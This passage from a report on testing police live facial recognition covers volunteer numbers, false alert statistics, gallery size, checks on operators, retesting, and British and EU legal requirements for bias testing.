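The National Physical Laboratory's street test is a good model, but volunteers in a local test should supply reference pictures about as old and as low in quality as those on the real watchlist. They should also be free to look at their phones. The laboratory ruled this out because it wanted to measure accuracy on the faces the system processed, but a police force needs to know how well the system works on everyone who walks past.

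The software should run at live speed on the computer and with the settings the force will use, including the minimum face size. It should also save scores well below the planned threshold. The laboratory logged every score from 35 upwards, so it could calculate both error rates at any higher threshold from the same run.

### How many volunteers?

To estimate a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of p to within a margin of d, a tester needs about

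n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent people. For a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 150 people if the system finds 89% of them and 385 if it finds 50%. A force that does not know which to expect should plan for 385.

Recording several walks by each person can reduce the number of people needed. In the laboratory's test, with about ten walks each, individual TPIRs had a standard deviation of about 18 points. At that spread, 50 people would be enough for a 5-point margin of error.

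Differences between days then become the main problem. Even after allowing for chance among the volunteers, the laboratory's results varied from day to day with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. A test on a single day could be almost 7 points away from the long-run average, however many people took part. With 100 people, 20 on each of five days, the margin would be about 4.6 points. These figures are rough because the laboratory's data cover only five days, with different people and places.

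False alerts require far more people because they are so rare. By the rule of three, a test needs about 3,000 independent people and no false alerts to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, gets the same number and points out that zero errors is the most favourable result possible. Even a good product can fail such a test through bad luck. A larger test can allow a few false alerts and still show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000:

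| False alerts allowed | People needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 3,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 65% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 86% | over 99% |

To estimate the error rate rather than only bound it, testers often use the "rule of 30". They choose a sample large enough to expect 30 errors, which gives 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that takes 30,000 searches. Iyer warns against testing until 30 errors have appeared, because the sample size would then depend on chance. Iyer also notes that the rule has no mathematical justification when the same enrolled people appear in many trials.

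The 3,000 people cover only one group, so a force would need 18,000 to test six groups separately. If the force allowed no false alerts in any group, a product with an actual false alert rate of 1 in 10,000 in every group would pass all six tests only 17% of the time.

Testers can measure the overall false alert rate on the public instead of volunteers, because a busy site has tens of thousands of passers-by a day and officers can check the identity of anyone who triggers an alert. Testers can't measure the rate for each ethnic group this way, because nobody knows the ethnicity of everyone in the crowd. ISO's 2024 standard advises against inferring ethnicity from the face image, since whatever distorts the image could affect both the guess and the recognition result.

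### Saving numbers with a larger gallery

A larger gallery can reduce the number of people needed, as it did in the laboratory's test. If false alerts grow in proportion to the gallery, a gallery 100 times as large would reduce the 3,000 people to 30.

The saving depends on false alerts being spread fairly evenly across people. In the earlier example, one person in 100 caused all the false alerts. With a watchlist of 1,800, that system's false alert rate is 0.16%, so it should fail. The table shows how often it would pass a test that allows no false alerts:

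| Gallery used in the test | People | Chance that this system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800, the real size | 3,000 | under 1% |
| 18,000 | 300 | 8% |
| 180,000 | 30 | 74% |

A system usually passes the smallest test because the test probably doesn't include anyone the system has trouble with. Testing ten times as many people, or 300 per group and 1,800 for six groups, is a more reasonable compromise.

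The extra pictures also have to resemble those on the real watchlist. Custody photographs include few side views, and a side view led to one of Essex's false alerts. The force should therefore test with its actual watchlist as well as the enlarged one.

Modelling the scores can also reduce the number of people a test needs. iTeh Standards' *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* describes an international standard for estimating rare false matches when a very large test is impractical. A simple version can be applied to the Corsight results, where raising the threshold by 3.5 roughly halved the false alert rate. Starting from the 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45, this trend gives a rate of about 1 in 30,000 at a threshold of 63 with a watchlist of 18,000. The estimate is based on 27 people rather than a count of zero, but it assumes that the trend continues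 above 61, where the laboratory saw no false alerts.

### Test the live system and its operators

A replay cannot measure how quickly an alert reaches an officer. If it takes ten seconds, someone walking at normal speed will be 14 metres further on. To measure this delay, the force needs a live check with officers or staff on what the College of Policing calls a "Blue Watchlist". The operators should not know when these people will pass, or they may watch the screen more carefully than usual.

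The live check can be small if it only has to detect a serious failure. Suppose 30 people walk past once each, and the system has to recognise at least 21 of them. A system with a true TPIR of 50% would pass about 2% of the time, and one with a TPIR of 89% would almost always pass. A check of this size would show whether Essex's system now performs more like the Cambridge result or the laboratory result, though the force should repeat it on several days.

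Operators need a separate test because real false alerts are too rare to show how well operators catch them. The force could stage a session that mixes correct alerts with lookalikes and record how many of each the operators accept. About 100 decisions on lookalikes would give the acceptance rate to within 10 percentage points, if the decisions came from many operators. The test should use the people who will do the job, because results from one team may not apply to another. The Policing Project notes that people tend to recognise faces of their own race more accurately.

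For searches with still images, the force can run the test suggested for Robert Williams's case and let investigators handle the results as they would in a real investigation. The useful outcome is their final conclusion, in which they may name the right person, the wrong person or nobody. This directly measures the combined effect of human and algorithm error, which Peterson and colleagues list among the unresolved concerns about police use.

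### When to test again

A test result applies only to the software version, cameras and settings used in the test, so Essex's two published tests no longer match its system. Corsight has since added a feature for managing camera settings, which Jennings says would help with adding a new wide lens. A wider lens covers more of the street but puts fewer pixels on each face, so it could undo some of the benefit of better software.

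After a software update, the force can replay its saved video, which takes little effort and shows directly what the update changed. The force needs new video if it changes the camera, lens or site, or if the light changes a lot, as it does between summer afternoons and winter evenings. If the watchlist grows or starts to include poorer pictures, the force should also repeat the test for false alerts.

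### What the law and the standards require

British police have a legal duty to look into whether their software is biased. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its trials of live facial recognition and won on appeal in 2020. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the force broke its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges saw no clear evidence that it was biased, so a force can break the law by failing to check software that later turns out to be fair.

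The appeal judges rejected a lower court's view that the force was excused because nobody had suggested, when the trial of the software began in 2017, that it might discriminate. In a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Court rules AI breaks equality laws*, they said the force had never satisfied itself about bias, "either directly or by way of independent verification". Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the underlying question as whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing, and in Bridges the court placed at least the first step on the police.

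But the judgment sets no standard for a test's size or realism. Goudie (2020) notes in *PSED* that the duty concerns process, not outcome. Jennings interprets the duty as requiring forces to make reasonable efforts to get details of independent tests from the supplier, since there is no nationally agreed standard. That seems too little when those tests used different images, a different threshold or an older version of the system.

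In November 2026, the Home Office promised to make clear that police technologies must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. According to its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a planned watchdog will have powers to enforce standards. The government says its new algorithm for searching still images is "without bias" and that forces can start using it in 2027. The announcement does not mention a minimum TPIR or tests on street images. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan but asks how national technical standards will emerge.

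The international standards are more specific about method, though they are voluntary. The ISO (2012) standard for operational tests allows three sources of data: ordinary use, ordinary use with extra logging, and a separate group of test subjects. A street test needs all three, because ordinary use shows false alerts, extra logging records scores below the threshold, and test subjects reveal misses. ISO confirmed this standard in 2024 but says its newer standard on demographic differences is already due for revision.

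The EU's AI Act regulates most parts of such a plan. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include face recognition searches, to test them against measures and thresholds defined in advance. Article 10 requires the test data to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the setting where the system will be used. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the instructions. Article 60 allows real-world tests under an approved plan, normally with the informed consent of the people tested. Law enforcement tests don't need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible.

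The Act sets no numerical limit on misses or false alerts, and most of these duties fall on the developer, not the police force. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as face recognition, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a European buyer who wants this evidence has to ask for it in the contract.

### Objections to local testing

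The Policing Project accepts that staged tests are expensive and suggests that a state or national agency should run them. This makes sense for measuring false alerts in each demographic group, which requires thousands of people or a very large gallery. Misses are much cheaper to measure. The laboratory's volunteers needed at least a minute for each round trip, so 1,000 walks would take about 17 hours, plus staff time to log them. A national laboratory could test each software version for false alerts, and each force could test for misses at its own sites. The cost is modest compared with the £11 million the Home Office is spending on more camera vans.

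Privacy is a serious objection to testing, because a badly run test could itself become a form of surveillance. A test records people who have nothing to do with it, and a larger gallery may expose thousands of custody photographs to another search. The laboratory kept no identifying data on the crowd, discarded their alerts, and removed the face images from its results before analysing them. Apila found that thresholds set on computer-generated faces did not transfer well to real ones, so such faces may not be a good replacement for the custody photographs.

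Consent is easier to get from volunteers than from the public. The laboratory's volunteers agreed to further police evaluations of face recognition, so the laboratory could reuse the 2022 video to test Corsight's software. A force can't realistically ask every passer-by for consent, but it can put up signs, leave another route open and delete footage of people who didn't volunteer after a fixed period. Once that footage is deleted, though, replaying the video no longer tests whether the software can keep up with a busy street.

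**Results that hold for one site only.** A local test cannot fully explain why a system did well or badly. Poor results could be due to the light, the lens or the crowd, and ISO's 2024 standard says that operational tests often cannot separate such factors. But a police force that wants to use a camera in Chelmsford mainly needs to know how it performs there. Results become more useful elsewhere if forces publish a description of their images along with the error rates. Another force could then look for a site with similar face sizes and light, and with enough sites, testers could estimate how much TPIR usually varies between them.

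The Policing Project correctly points out that NIST does not test with a police force's own search images or gallery, and that human reviewers can add errors as well as catch them. It is responding to some supporters of police use, who argue that NIST's tests and a human check of every match make local testing unnecessary. But the Policing Project's brief goes too far in calling operational testing the only way to know real-world accuracy, because in real investigations nobody may ever learn who was in the picture. Police would have to plant cases with known answers among the real ones, and the Policing Project says that no agreed protocol for operational testing exists yet.
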